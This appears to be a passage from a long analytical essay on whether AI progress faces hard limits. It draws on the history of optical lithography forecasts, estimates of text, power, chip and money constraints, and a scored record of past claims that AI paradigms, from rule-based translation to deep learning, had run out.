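|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | 3 years on average |
| No | Yes | 1 | 7 years |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | More than 11 years on average |
| Yes | No | 2 | Never |

Machines using 248 nm light, for example, took eleven years to overtake those using 365 nm. Existing resists did not work well at the shorter wavelength, and chemists needed several years to develop one that did. Meanwhile, a new kind of mask improved the older machines' resolution from 500 nm to 350 nm.

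In the two cases in the bottom row, electron beams and X-rays, the old machine stayed in use only because these alternatives were not ready. A different optical machine, which could use existing masks and resists, then quickly replaced it.

The pattern is clear, but it comes from ten cases in one industry. Adner and Kapoor also measured the old machine's room to improve by how much it improved after its rival's launch. Manufacturers have little reason to keep developing a machine that customers are abandoning, so a fast takeover could produce a low score even if the machine had room to improve. Their 32 expert interviewees agreed about which machines had been near their limits, but they also knew the outcomes. The study is still good evidence that we can infer little from a rival's better specifications about how close the old technology is to its limit.

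### Extreme ultraviolet machines

The most advanced machines now use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Ordinary lenses absorb it, so the machines use mirrors. Hecht (2023), in *Hiroo Kinoshita*, explains that about a dozen mirrors, each reflecting 70% of the light that reaches it, leave only about 1.4% of the original light. Development took more than 30 years.

ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists an aperture of 0.33 and a resolution of 13 nm for the standard machine, and 0.55 and 8 nm for the newer "High NA" machine. The formula then gives process factors of 0.32 and 0.33, which leaves some room above the floor of 0.25. At that floor, the newer machine could print 6 nm features in one exposure.

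In July 2026, Intel began shipping processors made partly with High NA machines, according to ASML (2026, *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*). The machines cost about $380 million each (Cutress 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*). Lapedus reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has no near-term plans to use them because of the expense (*ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*).

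Whether EUV still counts as optical lithography affects how we judge the old forecasts, but its name doesn't settle the question. Researchers called the radiation "soft X-rays" until the 1990s, and Hecht says a manager suggested the new name because it sounded like deep ultraviolet, which chipmakers already trusted. Chip History's *Nat Ceglio* credits someone else with the name, but also says that "X-ray" had become unsellable.

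EUV should count as a successor to optical lithography when we score the forecasts, because forecasters such as Derbyshire (1998, in *Deciphering Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*) and Levinson (2002) had listed it as one in advance. On that basis, optical lithography lost the finest layers of the most advanced chips when manufacturers adopted EUV around 2019. That was about three decades later than the experts of 1977 had expected. For someone who only wants to know whether chip features can keep shrinking, it makes more sense to treat the two as one technology, since the same formula describes both.

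### Four questions to ask about a claimed limit

The lithography forecasts suggest four checks.

- Which part of the limit is a law of nature? In lithography it was the floor of 0.25, and even that applies only to a pattern printed in one exposure.
- Which part is current practice? The aperture of 0.167 and the demand for a generous depth of focus both belonged here.
- Who would gain by moving it? Lens makers and resist makers could sell better products, and chipmakers could keep using machines they understood.
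- What would it cost? Brueck expected that splitting a pattern between two exposures would get round the 37 nm limit, but would cost two or three times as much as printing it once.

The last question matters because engineers may be able to pass a limit and still choose not to.

### The supply of text for AI

Sutskever's comparison of internet text to fossil fuel is an argument that an input is scarce. The best-known estimate of the supply comes from *Will We Run Out of Data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. Their 2024 revision put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and reuse, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Their first version, in 2022, expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They became less pessimistic mainly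 because experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages work well and that models can learn from the same text several times.

The date of the shortage is not very sensitive to the total supply of text. Under the usual rule for spending compute efficiently, developers enlarge the model and its training text in equal proportion, so the text needed grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows 4-fold a year, the text needed doubles every year. Tripling the supply would therefore delay the shortage by only 1.6 years. Hubbert's peak date was similarly insensitive to his estimate of total oil.

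No law of nature fixes how much text a model needs, and AI companies have a strong incentive to reduce the amount. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text, but that further repetition eventually stopped helping. Rewriting the text can help more than repeating it. In its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2, Moonshot AI found that training once on each of ten rewritten versions of encyclopedia text produced a score of 28.9% on a test of factual questions, compared with 23.8% for training ten times on the original.

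Another approach uses extra compute to make up for missing text. Konwoo Kim and colleagues estimated in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025) that combining such methods could match the usual approach with about a fifth of the text. At the rate above, that would delay the shortage by 2.4 years. However, they used only 200 million tokens, and the saving may be smaller for large models.

Text written by models also carries a risk, since Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degrade when each generation trains on the previous one's output. Other researchers found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this, so the risk comes mainly from careless use. Patel and Han's 2026 experiments with older and newer text collections showed that better text selection also helps.

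Reinforcement learning largely avoids the shortage of text. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. METR's time horizons were still doubling every few months in late 2026, so there is little reason to expect AI progress to stop even if text runs short as predicted.

### Electric power and chips

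In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run each input would allow by 2030. For comparison, they estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Input | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
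| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^31 |

They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. Power was the tightest of these limits. A 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Most of that range is above the table's limit for a single site.

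The single-site limit reflects current practice. Companies can link several sites, as OpenAI did to train GPT-4.5, or build their own generators. Both options cost money and take time, but neither requires a scientific discovery. Physics does set a minimum energy for each operation on a conventional chip, but Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that efficiency could still improve roughly 200-fold.

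Chips are currently scarce. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reports that ASML expects demand for lithography machines to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers are already trying to secure orders for 2030. This could slow AI for several years, but the slowdown would be temporary because ASML is expanding and each new generation of chips does more work.

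### Money

Moore's 1995 paper contained a second forecast, which proved much more accurate than the one about optics. He extrapolated the chip industry's growth and found that its sales would reach 1% of world output by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. He thought 10% was impossible and anything much above 1% would be surprising, and he expected finance to come to control the pace of progress. In 2024, chip sales were about $630 billion, or roughly 0.6% of world output.

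The same arithmetic applies to AI. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If that growth continued, one run would cost $1 trillion by about 2035, close to 1% of today's world output. Companies might pay that if the returns were large enough, but their spending could not keep growing at that rate for much longer. Cost is the hardest input limit to get round, because most ways of relieving the others also cost money. Cheaper chips and more efficient methods can postpone it.

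### The floor under pretraining loss

No model can predict text perfectly, so the floor in a scaling law is the limit that looks most like a law of nature. But researchers estimate its value by fitting a curve, and the estimate depends on the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor at 1.69 in 2022. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.82 in 2024 when they refitted data recovered from the 2022 paper.

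That small difference greatly changes the estimated room for improvement. For a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the reducible loss is 0.25 under the first formula and 0.16 under the second, a drop of more than a third.

The floor also depends on the kind of text, how developers divide it into tokens, and how much of the preceding text the model receives. OpenAI's losses of about 0.9 on its own code are far below both estimates but do not refute them, because code is a different and often more predictable kind of text.

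Even a precisely known floor on loss would limit only how well a model predicts text, and o3 far surpassed GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Reinforcement learning may have its own ceilings, though. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues found in 2025 that scores on a fixed set of problems followed an S-curve as reinforcement-learning compute increased. Scores levelled off higher with some training recipes than with others, so a plateau with one recipe did not show how far reinforcement learning could go.

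## Whether earlier AI paradigms were recognised as exhausted at the time

When neither physics nor a scarce input clearly limits a technology, people usually ask experts whether it is near exhaustion. The lithography experts were wrong for decades. The record in AI is more mixed. Critics and researchers have been declaring its paradigms finished since the 1960s, and they have sometimes been right.

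To score a judgement about whether a paradigm is exhausted, one needs to know who made it and when, what evidence they had, whether it was right, and whether anyone acted on it. A correct call is a warning about a paradigm that did have little room left to improve. A false alarm is a warning about a technology that went on to improve a lot, and a miss is a forecast of large gains that never came.

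### Machine translation in the 1960s

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American agencies paid for programs that translated Russian scientific papers with dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Labs, to advise these agencies. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. The committee defined machine translation as useful text that no human had edited.

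ALPAC had unusually good evidence. In one study, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editing the output narrowed these gaps to 11% and 13%. But when Georgetown University's project resorted to editing in 1962, after eight years of work, its translations cost more than human ones and took slightly longer. Hutchins (1996) judged that ALPAC's appendix on measuring translation quality had as much impact as the report itself.

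ALPAC also saw why people had expected more of machine translation, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Output from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM was easier to read than that of four systems from the mid-1960s. But the 1954 program had translated simple or selected sentences, such as "TNT is produced from coal", while the later systems translated a real article on space biology.

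ALPAC's judgement was correct. Rule-based programs were useful for some tasks, such as rough translations for the US Air Force and Canadian weather forecasts, which have a tiny vocabulary, but they did not produce good unedited translations of general text. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, the next large advance came in the late 1980s, when IBM applied statistical methods it had developed for speech to translation. ALPAC had not foreseen this approach. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who believed that adequate translation would have to wait until machines could "understand" the text, whereas IBM's programs learned from the statistics of large collections of text.

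American funding for machine translation largely ended after the ALPAC report, as *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* recounts in Communications of the ACM. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that only a few American institutions had projects in the field. The technology's limits were only part of the case for cutting funding. Human translators were plentiful, and about 500 were looking for work through the employment service in Washington, which had no full-time vacancies for them. ALPAC admitted that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need. Pierce also recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, more than the $2 million a year the government had been spending on machine translation and related work.

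### Critics of symbolic AI

Machine translation was part of symbolic AI, a larger rule-based paradigm whose founders had high expectations for it. One of them, Herbert Simon, wrongly forecast in 1960 that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in any function in an organization.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked optimistic forecasts about AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He pointed out that one project after another had succeeded on easy tasks and then run into diminishing returns. He explained this by arguing that people see what matters in a situation without working through explicit alternatives. In his view, they rely on skills and experience that nobody can write out as rules, because applying any rule takes a further judgement about when it is relevant. If he was right, adding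 more rules to a program would not help.

Dreyfus's argument was weak because it assumed that a machine has to solve a problem the way people do. He had stressed how badly computers played chess, but in 1967 he lost to an MIT program. Bell Labs' Belle earned a US master's rating in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Both machines relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions, rather than seeing the board as a person does. Dreyfus was much closer to the truth about language and everyday common sense, where no such shortcut worked for symbolic programs.

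Many AI researchers dismissed Dreyfus at the time. But the historian Thomas Haigh attributes the field's shift in the 1970s from methods of reasoning to ways of representing knowledge partly to criticism from Dreyfus and others.

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) assessed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, wrote it after two months of reading and correspondence. He approved of work on industrial automation and on models of the brain, but thought the attempt to join them in a general science of intelligent machines was failing. He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 30 options at every step, looking ten steps ahead means considering 30^10, or about 590 trillion, sequences. A computer a thousand times faster can look only two steps further.

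Lighthill argued that programs coped only when their programmers built in a lot of human knowledge about a narrow problem. He noted that people who studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and this proved correct. He was also right about SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's admired program for conversing about toy blocks. He did not expect its methods to extend to a much wider world. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Winograd later said the program was never robust and its famous dialogue had been carefully scripted.

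Lighthill's predictions about particular tasks were less accurate. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", but by 1996 commercial cheque readers were recognising handwritten digits with technology from Bell Labs. Those readers used neural networks, so he was wrong about AI as a whole but arguably right about symbolic methods.

John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, replied that Lighthill's scheme left out the field's main scientific aim, the study of problem solving for its own sake. But he conceded in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the research had been "only moderately successful". He had bet £250 that chess programs would surpass an experienced amateur by 1978, and he lost. He also believed that master-level play would take more than improvements to existing search methods. Belle reached that level five years later with fast, specialized search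 hardware, so even a defender of symbolic AI had underestimated search, one of its oldest methods.

### When funding is a poor guide

The online edition of Lighthill's report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. That reaction is weak evidence that he was right, because the council may have wanted his conclusion before he reached it. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council indicated quite strongly what it expected him to say. According to Communications of the ACM, the report's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

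American AI funding changed for reasons unrelated to technical progress. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA, the defence research agency that paid for most American AI research, from funding work without a direct military purpose. The field still grew, with membership of the main American association of AI researchers rising from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, or 23% a year. But membership doesn't measure technical progress either, since a field can attract people even when its methods have stopped improving.

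ARPA began a large speech recognition programme in the early 1970s, and in 1976 one of its systems, Harpy, met the target of understanding sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. ARPA still declined to pay for a successor programme, and many people remembered the effort as a failure.

### The expert-systems boom

In the 1980s money returned to symbolic AI through expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best-known was XCON, which configured customers' orders for the computer maker DEC. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

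At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed whether the AI boom would end badly. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), records Roger Schank's warning of a coming collapse. Marvin Minsky is popularly credited with the same warning, but he was not on the panel.

Drew McDermott, who introduced the discussion, described a worst case in which military projects failed within five years, start-ups closed and researchers renamed their work to avoid the stigma. He called this an "AI Winter" and thought even a milder version unlikely. Schank was gloomier and explained how it could happen. He said large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When these groups disappointed their employers, executives would complain to senior officials in Washington, who would then cut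 research.

The other panellists were more hopeful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, as ARPA was now called, expected a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would continue and probably increase. When an audience member asked whether AI might suffer the same fate as the speech programme, Ohlander blamed politics for what had happened to the programme and said there was no chance of a repeat. John McDermott, who had designed XCON, thought disappointed customers would become better informed rather than turn away.

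DARPA abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems collapsed soon afterwards. Schank was right about the collapse, while Ohlander and both McDermotts did not foresee it. But their forecasts were mostly about customers and funders. B. Chandrasekaran came closest to a technical diagnosis when he criticized people who had seen a few working systems and concluded that they needed only more of the same, such as 30,000 rules. Even he expected no more than an "AI dusk".

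It is less clear that the technology itself was exhausted. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, a high estimate, they would have cost about $12 million a year, well below the savings DEC reported. Few other companies had such a valuable use for the technology or could find the staff. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* blames specialized hardware that could not compete with cheap desktop computers, which was a commercial problem rather than a limit on what rules could do. In the 1990s companies kept using similar rules under the name "business logic".

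Cyc, a project Doug Lenat began in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge, is better evidence. Lenat estimated that after about 2,000 person-years of work the system would know enough to learn the rest by reading. By 2017 his team had written 24.5 million rules, but Cyc was still nowhere near general intelligence. A sudden loss of interest cannot easily explain that result, because the team kept working for over thirty years, long after the boom ended.

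### Neural networks written off twice

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, was an early neural network with one layer of adjustable weights. In its simplest form, with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if

w1x1 + w2x2 > θ

and 0 otherwise. Here x1 and x2 are the inputs, w1 and w2 are the weights, and θ is a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons cannot learn some simple patterns. The best-known example is XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

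- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so θ ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w1 > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w2 > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

The second and third conditions together require w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, which contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can help. Minsky and Papert also proved much more general results. For instance, to tell whether an image has an odd number of black dots, a perceptron needs at least one detector connected to every point in the image.

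A second layer removes the difficulty in the example. One inner unit responds when at least one input is 1, another responds when both are, and the output unit fires if the first responds and the second does not. But nobody at the time had a good general method for training the inner units. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but they also suspected, wrongly, that adding layers would prove "sterile". They presented this as an intuition for others to test.

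Many readers took Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) as proof that neural networks in general could not work. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), for which Mikel Olazaran interviewed people on both sides, argues that this belief owed as much to the rivalry with symbolic AI as to the book's mathematics. Researchers had known about the problems of single-layer networks before 1969, and symbolic AI was already winning the competition for money and students. Some groups kept working on neural networks throughout the 1970s.

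Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed learning programs that start from a random network because "none of them have met with any degree of success". Neglect helped make this judgement look correct, as also happened when disk-drive makers moved their engineers away from a component they thought mature. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized back-propagation, a method that trains a network's inner layers by working backwards from the errors in its output.

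Neural networks then fell out of favour again. By 2000 many researchers preferred support vector machines, which had a cleaner mathematical theory and were easier to train. Papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted that year at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to its organizers, as Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt recalled in 2003.

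The evidence for this second dismissal was poor. Banks were already using neural networks to read cheques. Simard and colleagues cut the error rate on a standard test of handwritten digits to 0.4%, compared with 0.56% for the best support vector machine. Larger networks mainly lacked computing power and training examples, so the slowdown was temporary.

### Speech recognition before deep learning

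The clearest measurements come from speech recognition and computer vision. Pierce, who had been right about translation, argued in a 1969 letter that recognizing general speech would require nearly a native speaker's knowledge of the language. Bell Labs cut back its own research. In the 1970s an IBM group showed that statistics could replace much of this linguistic knowledge. According to Communications of the ACM, by 1984 the group's system could transcribe words from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe took all night to process one sentence.

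IBM's method became standard. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly parts of sounds, and learns how likely each state is to follow another. A second component, usually a mixture of bell curves called a Gaussian mixture, estimates how well each state matches the recording.

In 1996 Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan warned that years of tuning had left speech recognition at a local optimum, where almost any really new idea would at first raise the error rate. Bourlard and Morgan were already combining neural networks with hidden Markov models, the approach that eventually won. But the warning was early, since IBM reported that its error rate on telephone conversations fell from 43% in 1995 to 15.2% in 2004, before deep networks arrived.

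Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft published the decisive result in 2011. They replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network, which cut the word error rate on a test of telephone speech from 27.4% to 18.5% when both systems were trained on 309 hours of recordings. A Gaussian system trained on about 2,000 hours reached 18.6%, so the old component could still improve, but it needed over six times as much data. The new system kept the hidden Markov model, so anyone who had claimed that "hidden Markov speech recognition" had run out would have misidentified the component that was limiting it.

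### Object detection before deep learning

In the PASCAL VOC competition, programs had to find objects such as cars and dogs in photographs and draw a box around each. The score, mean average precision, is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms, and has a maximum of 100%. The leading programs relied on features designed by hand, such as the directions of edges in each part of the image. The table gives the best competition result for each year up to 2012, followed by the results of a deep neural network system by Ross Girshick and colleagues.

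| Year | Score | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 17% | |
| 2008 | 23% | 6 |
| 2009 | 28% | 5 |
| 2010 | 37% | 9 |
| 2011 | 41% | 4 |
| 2012 | 41% | 0 |
| 2013 | 53% | 12 |
| 2014 | 62% | 9 |

The test images changed in the early years, so the first few gains are approximate. In November 2013, Girshick and colleagues wrote that performance had "plateaued in the last few years". They were right, but they had already built the successor, which they introduced in the same paper. A neural network had won the ImageNet competition for classifying whole images a year earlier, and researchers at the competition's workshop had argued about whether that success would carry over to detection.

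In September 2012, Xiangxin Zhu and colleagues asked whether object detectors needed more data or better models. They varied the number of training examples and the complexity of the detector, which is a much better test than comparing yearly scores. Simple detectors stopped improving at about ten templates with 100 examples each. Detectors that shared parts between templates did better, so they concluded that the existing hand-designed features still had room for improvement. The ImageNet result came the following month, and most researchers soon moved to neural networks, so nobody found out how much more the hand-designed features could have improved.

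### How reliable the experts were

| Judgement | Technology | Main evidence | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Symbolic AI | Early programs | Miss | Military funding continued |
| Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972 | Symbolic AI | Stalled projects, philosophy | Correct, except on chess | Little at first |
| ALPAC, 1966 | Translation by rules | Reading tests, costs | Correct | Funding dried up |
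| Pierce, 1969 | Speech recognition | General argument | False alarm | Bell Labs cut back |
| Readers of *Perceptrons*, 1970s | All neural networks | Proofs about one layer | False alarm | Textbooks dropped them |
| Lighthill, 1973 | General-purpose AI before 2000 | Literature, combinatorial explosion | Correct | British support fell |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Handwriting recognition | Slow progress | False alarm | Research continued |
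| Bourlard and colleagues, 1996 | Standard speech recognition | Years of tuning | False alarm (too early) | Few changed course |
| Many researchers, about 2000 | Neural networks | Training difficulties | False alarm | Work became marginal |
| Girshick and colleagues, 2013 | Hand-designed visual features | Competition scores | Correct, with successor in hand | Rapid switch |

The table omits the 1984 panel because its forecasts were mainly about money. Excluding Girshick and colleagues, who already had a successor method, the table contains eight warnings, three of them correct. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of correct warnings would be 9% to 76%.

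These warnings about earlier AI paradigms are famous, usually because something dramatic followed, and nobody has collected the ordinary ones that people forgot, so they are not a random sample. They are also not independent, since Lighthill cited ALPAC's report in support of his own. Surveys of researchers, such as the current ones about deep learning, at least include people whose opinions would otherwise never have become famous.

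Scoring with hindsight adds more uncertainty, because the judge decides what a critic meant after learning what happened. A harsh judge could count Dreyfus as wrong because of chess, which would leave two correct warnings, while a generous one could credit Lighthill on handwriting, because symbolic methods never solved it, and get four.

The list also omits how often experts warn about healthy paradigms, which matters most when deciding how much to trust a warning. Suppose 20 of every 100 slowing paradigms are exhausted, and experts warn about 60% of those and 30% of the 80 healthy ones. They will issue 12 correct warnings and 24 false alarms, so only a third of their warnings will be right. If they warned about just 5% of the healthy paradigms, three quarters of their warnings would be right. To learn which case is closer to reality, historians would have to count the healthy paradigms that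 nobody warned about.

The reasons behind a warning seem to be a better guide to whether it is right than the reputation of the person giving it. Pierce was right about machine translation when his committee had reading tests and cost figures for a specific technology, but wrong about speech recognition when he relied on a general argument. The worst false alarm came from applying a valid proof about single-layer networks to multilayer ones.

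## The record of claims that deep learning has reached its limit

Since 2018, critics have warned several times that deep learning was close to its limit, and large gains followed each warning. Narrower claims were more accurate. People who doubted in 2024 that more pretraining would be enough were largely right, and complaints that models are unreliable are still justified.

### Marcus's warnings in 2018 and 2022

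Gary Marcus gave one of the best-known early warnings in January 2018. His paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* listed ten weaknesses of the technology. For example, it needed huge amounts of data, could not draw open-ended inferences from a text, and often gave untrustworthy answers. Marcus thought deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and would need other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any intellectual task that people can.

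Part of Marcus's evidence was a remark by the Google researcher François Chollet that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech. This was reasonable for image classification. By 2017 the best program in the ImageNet competition included the right label among its first five guesses about 98% of the time. But that meant only that the benchmark had little room left for improvement, and the next large gains came in language, where researchers had barely begun to use transformers. Later models routinely draw the open-ended inferences that Marcus found missing. The wall did not appear, although his claim was not strictly false because he had hedged it with "may well be".

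Marcus made the claim more forcefully in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), which opens with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2022, but one person's failed forecast about a profession is weak evidence of a technical limit. Marcus had better evidence from language models, which were becoming more fluent as they grew but improving much less in reasoning and truthfulness. He also argued for adding symbolic programs to deep learning, noting that a symbolic program had easily beaten the best neural network in a 2021 contest at the computer game NetHack.

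Nineteen days later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that part of the problem was that developers had been enlarging their models without training them on enough text. Their new model, Chinchilla, used the same training compute as an older one, Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and trained on almost five times as much text. It raised the score on a broad set of exam questions from 60% to 67.5%. In June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50% on a set of competition maths problems on which the best published result had been 7%. The weak progress in reasoning was temporary, and researchers removed its causes without abandoning deep learning.

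Marcus's proposed remedy has a mixed record. In 2024, DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with neural networks connected to formal proof software, which is close to what he recommended. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard a year later, with 35 points out of 42. That system worked in ordinary language without the proof software.

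In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That narrower claim is still open. But GPT-4, released a year later, would have surprised anyone who took the title literally, as a commenter on Marcus's newsletter pointed out.

### Reports of disappointing models in late 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that larger models were improving less than the leading companies had hoped. OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and was not reliably better at programming. Bloomberg added that a new version of Google's Gemini had not met the company's expectations, and that Anthropic's largest model had improved too little for its size and cost. The evidence came mostly from unnamed employees and private tests.

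These reports were about one method, pretraining, and they were largely accurate in claiming that more of it would not suffice. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Two months later, o3 beat it by more than 9 points on Epoch AI's index, and o3's gains came mainly from reinforcement learning.

The reports were misleading about AI as a whole. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a faster trend in AI capabilities since 2024, so journalists were reporting a slowdown while overall progress was speeding up. They also didn't make clear whether loss had fallen less than the scaling laws predicted, or had fallen as predicted but improved the models' abilities less than the companies wanted. The scaling laws would have been breaking down only in the first case.

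Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025) that there was "not a wall". He said that pretraining worked well but had inherently diminishing returns, because a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of compute. A much larger pretraining run also has to wait for a new data centre, which takes years, whereas OpenAI went from its first reasoning model to o3 in months.

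McGrew described a temporary slowdown and named its cause, and the recovery in OpenAI's pretraining loss by 2026 is consistent with his account. He was less accurate about reasoning, where he expected progress to keep slowing once companies had used up the easy improvements. METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, with no sign of such a slowdown yet.

Sutskever's prediction in December 2024 that pretraining "as we know it" would end is harder to score. Companies did turn to reinforcement learning and to text written by models, as he expected. But they also kept pretraining larger models, and he gave no date and no way to judge whether it had ended.

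### Claims about AGI and GPT-5 in 2025

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The news site Futurism reported this as a majority of researchers saying that companies were pouring billions into a dead end.

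The survey is useful evidence of what researchers believed, but it contains no forecast of a plateau to check against later results. A respondent could expect ten more years of large gains and still doubt that they would add up to AGI. The question also left "current approaches" undefined, so some respondents may have considered only pretraining while others included reinforcement learning.

Another survey suggests that such opinions deserve little weight. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The median estimate was almost three decades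 too late, on a question with a much clearer answer than the one about AGI.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI did not get much better than this. Some of the evidence was short-lived, because the system that automatically chose a suitable model for each question broke on the first day and made the answers worse.

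The disappointment also depended on which earlier model people compared GPT-5 with. GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but only about 3 points higher than o3, which had been out for less than four months. People who had used every model in between saw only the last, small improvement. GPT-5 also could not show whether larger pretraining runs still worked, because Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5.

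Language models kept improving, contrary to the idea that they had more or less stopped. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 on the index, 16 points above GPT-5. That is a gain of at least 1.1 points a month, compared with 0.8 a month between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Sutskever returned to the subject in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform AI, because models generalize much worse than people do. A few days later he clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

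Sutskever's claim is careful, and the gains of 2026 do not refute it. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4-fold a year, it will take about 3.3 years to grow 100-fold, so nobody can test the claim at that scale before early 2029. A test would also require Sutskever to specify what result would count as a transformation.

### Claims about money, data and compute in 2026

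The technology writer Ed Zitron argued mainly from finance. In *AI Is Slowing Down*, Zitron (2026) estimates that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. He puts the total cost of 190 gigawatts of planned data centres at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. However, at his own figure of $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion, which makes his case stronger. He puts new data-centre debt at barely $250 billion a year and thinks it would have to rise to between $500 billion and $1 trillion. Even at $1 trillion a year, borrowing $15.2 trillion would take about 15 years, so companies will probably not build all of these data centres soon.

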